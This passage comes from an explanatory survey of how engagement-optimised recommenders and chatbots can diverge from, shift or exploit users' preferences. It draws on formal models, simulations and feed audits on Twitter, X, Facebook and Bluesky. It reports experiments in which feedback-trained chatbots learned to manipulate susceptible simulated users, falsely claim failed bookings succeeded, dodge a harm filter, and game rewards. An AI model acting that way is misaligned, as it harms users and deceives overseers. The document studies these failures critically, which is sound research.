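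Moreish content is often also more enjoyable. Suppose that raising p in the earlier example also raises v, by 0.4 times as much. At p = 0.5, sessions average 11 items and utility has risen from 5 to 6. At p = 0.8, sessions average 14 items, but utility has fallen to 4.2. The user quits just below p = 0.9, when sessions average nearly 19 items. An operator that refused all moreish content would miss the early gain in utility, while one that maximised session length would raise p well past the point where utility peaks.

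Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most useful, it must be more moreish, hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, or both. The second can happen without any impulsive behaviour. Suppose someone learns to fix a tap from two videos worth 3 each. If W, the value of spending the time elsewhere, is 1 per video, the net gain is 4. If a creator spreads the same instruction over five videos worth 1.2 each, the net gain falls to 1 while engagement more than doubles.

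They also prove a guarantee for the good case. Suppose p never exceeds a limit α, and the average value of every kind of content lies within β of some figure v₀. Choosing by engagement then costs the user at most

2β × (session length at the user's best point) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

If α is 0.05, v₀ is 1.5, W is 1 and ideal sessions are ten items long, a β of 0.01 limits the loss to 0.28, which is small compared with a utility of about 5. A β of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 2.1. The actual loss may be much smaller than this limit, but values in a feed that mixes news, jokes and friends' photographs probably vary too much for the guarantee to be very reassuring.

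Design also changes p. Autoplay removes a moment when the reflective self might take over, while a break reminder adds one. Having to choose from a screen of thumbnails interrupts the impulse left by the last video, but each thumbnail can trigger a new impulse. If each independently has a 20 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five will is 67 percent. More thumbnails also make it more likely that the user will find something good, so an operator that chooses the number to maximise engagement will tend to show too many, though Kleinberg and colleagues found exceptions. The model fits a chat system less well because the user normally has to write something before the next reply arrives.

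Finding out how moreish real feeds are requires experiments on self-control and on what users say about their feeds, which later sections cover. The model also assumes that people's tastes are fixed, so it leaves out changes in preferences caused by the feed.

### Temptation and the alternatives

Kleinberg and colleagues are mainly concerned with how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, looked at what people pick, which matters more on services such as Netflix, where one choice can take up an evening. In their model, each item offers a given user some enrichment, meaning whatever the user really wants to get out of viewing, and some temptation, its appeal at the moment of choice. The user takes the option with the highest score:

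choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely a person's choices follow enrichment. Here is an invented example with λ at 0.25.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Comedy | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Clickbait video | 0 | 9 | 6.75 |
| Reading gossip on another app | 1 | 5 | 4 |

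If the service recommends only the documentary, the user leaves to read gossip and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the comedy, the user watches it and gets 5. If it recommends the clickbait alongside the comedy, the user gets 0. An extra option can do any amount of harm here, whereas in the standard theory of choice it does none, because people can ignore it.

Recommending only worthy things therefore fails too. One of the paper's authors rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a fifteen-hour flight with little else to do.

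The best recommendation also depends on what the user would do otherwise. Suppose the alternative is revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 1. Revising scores only 3, so even the documentary would draw the user away from something better, and the service would do most good by recommending nothing. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) applies a similar test to outings. One version of the paper's recommender suggests a trip only if it is likely to be worth the time and money spent getting there.

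Anwar and colleagues designed a method that weighs an item's enrichment against the chance that the user will choose it over the alternative. In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, it did better than ranking by clicks, ratings or enrichment alone. When the alternatives were tempting but unenriching, ranking by clicks also beat ranking by enrichment, because it kept users away from something worse. Engagement can therefore be a useful aim for a service whose rivals are bad for people.

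A further test used MovieLens, a dataset of 32 million film ratings. The dataset does not record which films people were offered, so the researchers reconstructed the offers and then simulated viewing with their own fitted model. A method designed for that model should do well in such a test even if real viewers behave differently.

### Why behavioural data favour impulse

Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that a network trained on behaviour learns people's reflexes better than their judgements, even when the operator records many kinds of behaviour. Fast emotional reactions happen more often than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, so they supply more training examples and are easier to predict.

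Lerman offers this as a position to investigate, without an experiment, and the argument has a gap because an operator doesn't have to reward everything it can predict. X's network, for instance, predicts whether a user will report a post, and X gives that prediction a negative weight. But predictability can affect a ranking even when the weights look fair. Suppose an operator gives equal weight to whether someone will react to a post now and whether they will be glad next week to have read it. If the network can hardly predict whether they will be glad, it will give every post nearly the same score for that, and the order of the feed will depend almost entirely on the predicted reactions.

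### The case for trusting what people do

Defenders of revealed preference reply that people keep returning to these products freely, whereas they can give a flattering survey answer without having to act on it. Anwar and colleagues cite an earlier study of the DVD rental service Quickflix, which found that customers watched films in a different order from the one in which they had queued them. The plans may have been the mistake, although the difference is usually interpreted as a failure to live up to them. Someone who queues a demanding film may imagine themselves as more serious than they are, and may be a better judge on Friday night of what would do them good.

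The argument that users return because they benefit has some force within the two-selves model, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. The user whose feed has a p of 0.8 still gains 1 from each session, and is right to come back. But we can't tell from their return that the previous version gave them 5. A person can sensibly keep using a product that a series of A/B tests has made worse for them, as long as it is still better than nothing. The product can also make not using it worse, because anyone who leaves alone may lose touch with friends. A whole group may therefore return to a feed that none of them likes.

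Users could perhaps correct the feed themselves by refusing tempting items now to get better ones later. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models this with a reflective self that decides whether to engage with an item and an impulsive self that determines for how long. Whether the strategy works depends on how much weight the user puts on future sessions. It is also demanding, because users would have to consider how each click affects their later recommendations as well as whether they want to see the video.

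### Why should the reflective self count as the true one?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues for this view using Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it. An addict who hates his craving for a drug acts on that craving when he takes the drug, but he does not endorse it. Frankfurt held that such a person is estranged from himself, and that people make a desire their own by identifying with it.

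Brown also applies an objection that the economist Amartya Sen made in the 1970s. Someone who watches a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a treat or feeling ashamed of having bought another packet. Brown lists six explanations for a user who skips one video and stops for twelve seconds on the next:

- The user enjoys such videos and wants more.
- The video was eye-catching, and the user has no preference between the two kinds.
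- It was eye-catching, but the user considers it a waste of time and would rather have the kind they skipped.
- The user considers both kinds a waste of time and wants a third.
- The user looked up because their spouse was talking.
- The user watched out of dislike and wants no more of it.

A recommender that learns only from watch time treats all six alike.

Sen's objection shows that behaviour is not enough evidence of what people want, but people may also be wrong about themselves when they reflect. Brown accepts that people construct some of their considered desires, sometimes only when asked, so a survey question may help create the preference it is supposed to measure.

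People may also be slow to recognise what they want. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and music with lesbian or bisexual themes. Brown warns that users can misread such patterns, because a recommender may be responding to something else, such as where they live. But if the recommendations did reflect what House had been choosing, her choices reflected her sexuality before she recognised it herself. A rule that always favoured people's considered views over their behaviour would favour views shaped by shame as well as those based on good sense.

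Anwar and colleagues deny that favouring enrichment is paternalistic. They argue that any recommender has to serve either the user's impulsive self or the reflective one, and that users who could choose at the outset would pick a recommender that helps them resist temptation. The first claim is persuasive, because ranking by clicks also involves deciding which of a user's desires should count. The second is close to circular, because it assumes that the reflective self makes the choice.

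The case for favouring people's reflective preferences over their impulses is stronger when it is more limited. On reflection, people can compare an hour of videos with sleep, work or seeing a friend, whereas an impulse responds only to what is on the screen. In experiments on self-control, many people also choose to limit their own use, and anyone who infers preferences from choices has to count that choice along with the scrolling. Operators therefore have good reason to ask people what they want and to take the answer seriously, without assuming that every hour of light entertainment is a lapse.

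### How far does retention repair the gap?

Companies have better evidence if they track whether people come back as well as how long they stay. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app. Suppose that v stays at 1.5 and users differ in their alternatives, with W spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. Everyone uses the original feed. Raising q to 13/14 drives nobody away, but raising p to 0.8 drives away the 43 percent of users with the best alternatives. A company that counts active users can therefore tell these two changes apart, which it could not do from session length.

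But if W runs only from 0.5 to 1, nobody leaves in either case. With the more moreish feed, every user loses between 2 and 4 units of utility per session, and average use rises by 40 percent. People quit only when the harm outweighs everything else the product does for them, so smaller losses do not affect retention.

A more ambitious approach uses the timing of return visits. In *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Meta assume that each session raises the chance of another visit in two ways. Its moreishness gives a boost that fades quickly, and its real value gives one that fades slowly:

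rate of visits = base rate + sum over past sessions of (fast-fading boost from moreishness + slow-fading boost from value)

Under certain conditions, enough data on when users return can provably separate the two boosts. A service could then recommend whatever has the most lasting effect.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data, and it needed large amounts. One test used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, which would take a person opening an app twenty times a day about 140 years to produce. A real service would therefore have to pool data across people. The method also depends on the boost from moreishness fading faster than the boost from value. When the two lasted equally long, the method could not reliably identify which content produced which boost. A lasting habit could make the boost from moreishness persist in this way, and the model leaves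 out long-term addiction. The researchers warn that a company could raise its number of daily active users, the measure in OpenAI's 2025 target, by supplying enough moreish content to keep triggering the next visit.

Return visits are expected to give better information, on average, than engagement within a session, and some evidence supports this. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), several platforms reported that users' predicted answers to at least one survey question about individual items correlated with long-term retention. Predicted answers to other questions did not, and the result depended on the wording of the question and on how the platform defined retention. The platforms had published no clear evidence that outsiders could check.

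Retention may be least informative about the people most at risk. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated users who form habits as well as plans, and gave them a recommender that maximised engagement. Users for whom the researchers made most content addictive usually fell into compulsive use. Those for whom most content was not addictive gradually left, so in a population like this one, the most loyal users are the ones the product harms most. Few users of either kind settled into moderate use.

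## Can a system learn to change or exploit its users?

In the two-selves model, people's tastes are fixed. If a feed can alter those tastes, an operator optimising for long-term engagement may gain by changing them as well as by catering to them. A change in a user's tastes caused by the system's own choices is called a preference shift.

Suppose a system chooses between two feeds for one user in each of ten rounds. A varied feed gets 0.5 units of engagement per round. A narrow feed, devoted to one kind of political outrage, gets 0.3 per round for the first three rounds because the user doesn't much care for it. By the fourth round the user's tastes have shifted, and the narrow feed gets 0.8.

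| Feed | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Narrow | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | 7 × 0.8 = 5.6 | 6.5 |

A system that looks one step ahead compares 0.5 for the varied feed with 0.3 for the narrow one and picks the varied feed every time. A system that maximises the ten-round total picks the narrow feed, even though nobody told it to change users and its objective includes only engagement. The choice depends on the horizon, which is the number of rounds whose engagement the system counts. The narrow feed gets 0.2 less engagement per round for three rounds and 0.3 more per round after that, so the totals are equal at five rounds and the narrow feed's is higher at any longer horizon.

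Reinforcement learning (RL) can find such plans by trying different actions, recording the rewards that follow, and gradually favouring sequences with high total reward. The software needs no concept of taste or persuasion to do this. If users who saw outrage early clicked more later, training will favour showing outrage early.

### Learning, change and profit

People often run together three things here: the system learning about the user, the user changing, and the system profiting from the change.

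A recommender can transform a user's feed just by learning what the user already likes. Luo and colleagues attribute the after-effects of the bedtime campaign to the recommender learning that some users already liked celebrity videos.

Users' beliefs about what they like can also change while their underlying tastes stay the same. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026), a work of economic theory, models people as inferring their own preferences from what they consume. They learn most when they try one good at a time, and little when the goods they try always come together. Whoever chooses what people are shown can therefore help them discover what they like or keep them mistaken about it, and a log of their clicks may look much the same in either case.

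In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), the user's goals stay the same while their reliance on an adviser grows:

next reliance = (1 − δ) × reliance + η × (1 − reliance)

Reliance is the share of the user's steering that goes through the adviser. η measures how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance, and is high for engaging or flattering messages. δ is the rate at which reliance fades. If both stay constant, reliance settles at η/(η + δ). With δ at 0.05, raising η from 0.05 to 0.2 increases that level from 50 to 80 percent. In the paper's example, a driver who has followed an assistant's directions for a year can no longer work out the route alone.

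A system learns to exploit changes in its users only if those changes raise its score and training reinforces the choices that caused them. A system can also raise its score without changing its users. The Meta chatbot that Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions did so by saying goodbye too often. Training over whole conversations doesn't prevent this. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model trained that way with simulated users kept gaining reward through tricks such as stacking up questions, while its results on a separate benchmark rose and then fell.

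### Recommenders that change simulated users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a learning system starts to gain from changing its own inputs, such as the people who use it. They built a simple game in which giving up half a point now brings a full point in the next round. A learner that counts only the present reward should never give up the half point, and ordinary learners of this kind almost never did.

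The researchers then added an outer loop that ran many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to make the sacrifice, although each learner's objective was as short-sighted as before. In a toy news recommender, the outer loop made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. Some drift was certain because the researchers had programmed users' interest in a topic to rise whenever the feed put it first. The experiment shows that changing the training method can increase the drift even when the stated goal stays the same.

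This matters for companies that avoid long-horizon training. A company that trains a ranker on short-term results but keeps whichever version retains the most users has added a similar outer loop, though the experiment didn't test that case. The researchers tried to prevent the problem by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none stayed long enough to benefit from its earlier actions. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news recommender.

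*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) introduces the term "user tampering" for manipulating users' opinions through recommendations to raise long-term engagement. A system can learn to do this if its recommendations affect opinions and it benefits from the effect. To distinguish exploiting a change in users from merely causing one, the paper compares the system's recommendations with those the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences. If they differ, the system is exploiting tampering.

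Their simulation had five users and thirty recommendations per session, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds. The researchers drew on studies of polarisation to build in a rule that articles from the opposing side make people more likely to click on their own side's, up to a 75 percent chance.

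The system learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of a session, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leanings. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, until halfway through the session, and left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse for right-wing users. The centrist user, whom the rule didn't affect, got centrist articles. At the 75 percent limit, fifteen left-wing articles would earn 11.25 clicks from the strong-left user, nearly as many as the 12 that thirty would have earned at the start.

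The extra profit was small. A crude alternative earned similar totals by recommending at random for ten rounds and then staying with the most successful source, yet repeated training kept arriving at the polarising strategy. The simulation shows that RL can find and use such an effect where one exists, but not how strong the effect is in real people.

### Measuring and penalising the shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to detect harmful shifts in users' tastes before a company releases a recommender. A network trained on past records of what users saw and chose predicts how their tastes would develop under the new recommender. The designer compares the predicted tastes with users' initial tastes and with those they would have developed under a random feed, which stands in for development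 without a recommender. The designer can then penalise departures from both when training the recommender.

The researchers tested this on simulated users who drift towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. The table shows how well the items these users chose matched their tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time (engagement) | Original tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
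|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon RL with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon RL produced the most engagement, but with items that users would have rated slightly negatively by their original preferences. The short-horizon recommender also shifted users' preferences, but less. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement from the penalty as slight, but it was 30 percent of the engagement that unpenalised RL produced, and few companies would readily give that up.

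These scores come from a simulation in which the researchers could read users' true tastes. When they had to estimate those tastes with the network, the estimated score for unpenalised RL, judged by users' original tastes, was 1.28 instead of −0.08. The penalised system still scored higher. The researchers also chose a setting in which manipulation would benefit the system, and they warn that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways.

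### When the standard of success can change

Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the rule depend on the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the system's actions alter that state. A recommender that adds up clicks then maximises

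total = sum over rounds of (value of this round to the person as they are in this round)

In one example, a user named Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him some, but doing so turns him into a believer, and he then awards it 100 points each time it shows him more. Over three or more rounds, the system scores highest by converting him. Bob would originally want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but once converted he would want it always to show them.

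The researchers prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that the person cannot reverse. If the best long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best available without it, every optimal strategy over a long enough horizon changes the person. As in the ten-round example, any lasting gain in reward eventually outweighs a temporary loss.

Shortening the planning horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait increases engagement now but erodes trust later, so a system that optimises only for the next step will keep recommending it. A system with a longer horizon can take the loss of trust into account. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

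### Chatbots that single out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of training a chatbot on its users' ratings. They started with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training. The chatbot talked to simulated users, whose thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings came from another language model, and training made well-rated replies more likely. They repeated this cycle several times in four settings.

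When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few cycles. It encouraged drug use and violence in therapy-style conversations, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers when users asked whether to try something harmful, and agreed with extreme political views. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

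The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy users susceptible. Background descriptions implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 percent while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the model wasn't told that anyone was gullible. In one example, two users whose details differed only in character traits got opposite treatment.

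These therapy exchanges lasted one reply, so the model exploited a weakness users already had and didn't need to change them. In the setting about risky decisions, the model came closer to profiting from a change in users. It made them more likely to act, and those who acted had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The researchers concede that this feedback was unrealistic.

Their remedies worked poorly. Adding safety data, even as 75 percent of the training material, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on standard safety tests. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, and none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the booking task, the model trained with the filter stopped lying about bookings and began talking people out of making them, which is harder to detect. When 2 percent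 of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a later study of similarly named tasks, also concludes that safety training can either reduce or increase harmful behaviour, depending on how researchers design the environment.

### A follow-up with hidden goals

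A model can target people only if it can tell them apart. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (*Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, on the emotional reactions of simulated users, and varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the writer is at fault.

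When training hid users' goals, the model became more lenient with everyone. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, it cleared at-fault writers of blame 3 to 4 points more often. It still distinguished them from blameless writers as well as before, but it cleared both groups more readily. Asking the model to tell them if they were wrong barely helped at-fault writers. Across the runs where a quarter or half of users sought validation, the rate at which it cleared them rose by 11 points with that request and 13 without it.

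When the goals were stated in words during training, the targeting reappeared. The model sided with validation-seekers at least 96 percent of the time, whether or not they were at fault. It sided with at-fault writers who had other goals less often than the original model did. Standard benchmarks again did not detect the problem.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Williams and colleagues' model had background details that distinguished its users, whereas the opening messages in Zhang and colleagues' training revealed little about what people wanted. A commercial chatbot that remembers months of conversation probably has better information about its users, so targeting is more plausible there.

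### How much evidence comes from real products?

There is good evidence that deployed systems learn about their users, but evidence that they change users' preferences is harder to obtain. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) points out that experiments on live services are limited by platform restrictions and short observation periods, while simulations depend on assumptions that may not hold outside the simulation.

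No published study appears to demonstrate that a deployed product has changed its users and benefited from the change. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured", and the chatbot experiments since then have used simulated users. The means do exist, since large platforms including Facebook and YouTube have used reinforcement learning in recommendation. The flattering GPT-4o update shows that a company can release a model that benefits from users' existing liking for approval, but not that the model increased that liking.

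Researchers couldn't tell from engagement records alone whether a system had learned to change or exploit its users. They would also need to know what users would have wanted under a different system, and whether the original system would have behaved differently if its choices couldn't affect them.

### Whose preferences count, before or after?

Even with perfect measurements, someone would have to judge which of a user's wishes a system should follow. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to order her a burger. Refusing overrides what she wants now, but ordering the burger defeats the purpose of her earlier request. If the assistant has eased her worries about her health in the meantime, it has partly shaped what she now wants.

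The paper compares eight rules for deciding which preferences a system should satisfy.

| Preferences to satisfy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores earlier objections to the change |
| Those the person had at the start | Can lock people into their first views |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | Rules out improving on that path, and can still reward influence |
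| Those of each moment, provided the system doesn't alter their development | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Those of the moment, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait and limits useful planning |
| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to justify the choice |
| Every set the person could come to have, compared with having no system | Often permits only inaction |

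Favouring a user's original preferences can lead a system to change that user. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An assistant that favoured this ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him in that life after he had come to hate it.

The mathematics also cannot identify which changes are bad. If Bob dreads opera instead of conspiracy theories, and comes to love it after one visit, the numbers can stay exactly the same even though the influence looks like education. Judging the change requires something from outside the model, and the person's later approval is not enough on its own, which also complicates any claim that they consented. Carroll and colleagues still think acceptable compromises are possible, because people help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which wishes should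 take priority.

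## Do engagement-ranked feeds show people what they say they want?

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues showed 806 American Twitter users posts from their own feeds and asked, post by post, whether they wanted to see more like them (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data, so they could not pick the most striking comparison afterwards.

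### The Twitter audit

The participants used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least fifty accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten posts in each person's engagement-ranked feed and hid the page so that nobody could read them in advance. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed, as a chronological feed. They left out adverts.

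Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each post, they judged which emotions the author expressed, which they felt themselves, and whether the post was political. If it was, they also rated how far left or right it leaned, whether it expressed hostility to a political out-group, and how it made them feel about their own side and the other one. Finally, they said whether they wanted to be shown posts like it, answering yes, no or indifferent.

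| Users' judgement | Engagement-ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by authors of political posts | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 SD |
| Partisanship (distance from the centre, left or right) | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Warmth towards the other political side after reading | −0.17 SD |
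| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 SD |

Readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey when they saw the ranked feed: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. The researchers had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, because companies select their algorithms partly by retention and people might be more likely to return to a pleasant feed. GPT-4's ratings of the posts showed the same pattern, so the results for anger and hostility do not depend on users reading their opponents uncharitably.

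The effects on stated preference are small. If yes is scored as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1, one SD is at most one point. The 0.18 SD gap for political posts therefore amounts to at most nine posts in a hundred changing from yes to no, and the 0.06 SD advantage across all posts amounts to at most three in a hundred changing from no to yes.

That small advantage is in some ways the more surprising result. Users wanted the posts chosen by Twitter's ranking only slightly more than the newest posts, and wanted its political choices less. A chronological feed shows posts without predicting what anyone wants, so it includes dull announcements and halves of other people's conversations. Twitter's ranking could choose from a much larger pool using detailed records of each user's behaviour, and the company's own A/B tests had found that it kept people on the service for longer.

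### Re-ranking by what users said

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the twenty or so posts each person had rated, put those marked yes first, broke ties at random and kept the top ten. Compared with the engagement-ranked feed, this one contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile posts.

The simulated feed was also more one-sided. Nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. The share of posts attacking the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the simulated feed and the engagement-ranked one.

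Agan and colleagues had found the opposite in an earlier study of Facebook, which defined groups by race or religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be a considered preference as well as a reflex.

The tilt towards readers' own side may be partly due to the small pool of posts, since the ranking algorithm had picked half of them. People might accept civil posts from opponents if the pool contained more such posts. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, the feed contained much less hostility and no longer showed readers more posts from their own side. The simulation also used answers that people had already given about each post, whereas a real platform would have to predict them.

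The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. About 53 percent were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33 percent of the Twitter users in a national election survey. The audit was also a snapshot, so it could not detect slower effects. If people learn to write angrier posts because the algorithm rewards them, the chronological feed will contain more angry posts too, and comparing the two feeds will understate the algorithm's effect.

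### What researchers have measured on X since

The audit describes the algorithm of early 2023, which X has since replaced. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of its question about whether users wanted each post, but there are newer measurements of the feed's contents. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compares the first hundred posts in the algorithmic and chronological feeds of several hundred American users, collected in the summer of 2023. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. News organisations supplied 11 percent of them, compared with 27 percent in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed had larger shares of posts from political activists (27 percent, compared with 22) and entertainment accounts (52 percent, compared with 42).

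Another experiment reordered posts within X's algorithmic feed. According to Northeastern University, people who saw more posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility became about two points cooler towards the other party on a hundred-point scale, and people who saw fewer became about two points warmer. Milli and colleagues note that moving such posts down the feed did not reduce how often people liked or shared posts, which suggests that such hostility adds little to engagement.

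### Young adults as feed designers

Twitter's users judged individual posts. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) instead asked Americans aged 18 to 24 what a whole news feed should contain. They first gave participants one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Some posts came from reliable sources, and others from conspiracy pages, partisan pages or outlets rated poorly by NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sources. Participants then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources than to the others, but had not engaged with reliable sources significantly more in the mock feed.

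Twenty of these people then acted as a feed's designer in an interview. Each picked one of three invented users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and named the values that this person's feed should serve. They ranked or discarded fifteen posts, then compared the result with the same posts ordered by their engagement on Facebook. Participants' own feeds put far more trustworthy sources at the top, and resembled the engagement ranking less than random orderings did. Participants also found their own feeds more satisfying.

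The feeds participants designed leaned left, as the participants did overall, while the engagement ranking leaned right. But the designed feeds mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement ranking did. This may be because people designing a feed for someone else think about what is good for a citizen, whereas people rating posts in their own feeds think about what they can stand to read. Another possible reason is that three in ten participants were political independents.

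This is weak evidence about how common the gap is. The researchers counted someone as having a gap if they engaged with a low-quality post after giving that kind of content no more than one coin. Splitting ten coins equally among eight posts would give each 1.25, so one coin is hardly a rejection. By the paper's count of dropouts, 34 of the 38 people who reached this test met the criterion, and the researchers excluded the other four. The satisfaction ratings are self-reports by people judging their own work. The interviews are more useful for explaining the gap. One participant liked a single conspiracy post and then received a flood of them. A feed can easily go wrong in this way even when it predicts behaviour well.

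The behavioural half of the result extends beyond this group. *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news* (Dolan, 2025) describes an analysis of millions of posts on seven platforms in which lower-quality news drew more engagement. But engagement records cannot show whether those users would have asked for such news.

### What happens when researchers change the feed?

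Three field experiments changed how people's feeds were ranked for weeks or months. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds around the 2020 American election. Gauthier and colleagues paid X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. William Brady of Northwestern University led a trial on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X that lets outsiders build their own feeds (Northwestern University, *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2026).

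| Change of feed | Sample and duration | Use | Attitudes or satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram: algorithm to chronological | Over 20,000 people on each, three months | About a fifth less time | No significant change in political attitudes |
| X: chronological to algorithm | 1,206 people, seven weeks | Engagement up 0.14 SD | Views on policy and current news 0.12 SD more conservative |
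| X: algorithm to chronological | 3,759 people, seven weeks | Engagement down 0.06 SD, within the margin of error | No significant change |
| Bluesky: engagement-ranked, chronological or redesigned feed | 2,000 people, eight weeks | No significant effect of engagement ranking on posting, liking or sharing | More enjoyment with the redesigned feed than with the engagement-ranked one after the election |

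*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) is the research team's summary of the Meta trial, from the Center for Social Media and Politics. Participants who kept the usual algorithmic feed spent 73 percent more time each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more. If time spent reveals preference, participants clearly preferred the algorithmic feed. But the trial mainly measured political outcomes, so it doesn't show whether people were glad of the extra time. Fortune (2023) reported that some participants who spent less time on Facebook or Instagram spent more on TikTok, YouTube and other sites.

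On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil posts by 43 percent compared with the usual feed. But it also increased political content by 15 percent and content from untrustworthy sources, which made up 2.6 percent of the usual feed, by 69 percent. People who say they want accurate and civil posts would therefore have gained in civility but lost in accuracy.

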